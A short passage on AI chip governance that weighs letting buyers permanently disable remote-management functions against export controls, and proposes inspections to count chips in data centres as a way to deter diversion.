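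Finally, a maker can let buyers switch functions off. A buyer who doesn't want remote management could disable it permanently with a fuse, then block the machine's outgoing traffic and watch for attempts to connect. This protects well against ordinary remote control, but a hidden trigger could still arrive in the data the accelerator processes.

Export enforcement conflicts with this offer. Smugglers will turn off any location check that customers can disable, so the maker would have to ask customers to accept a function they don't control. Inspections are the easiest way around this conflict, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without being able to control them. A government has a limited number of inspectors, so it would probably have to reserve surprise visits for the buyers and countries where diversion is most likely.
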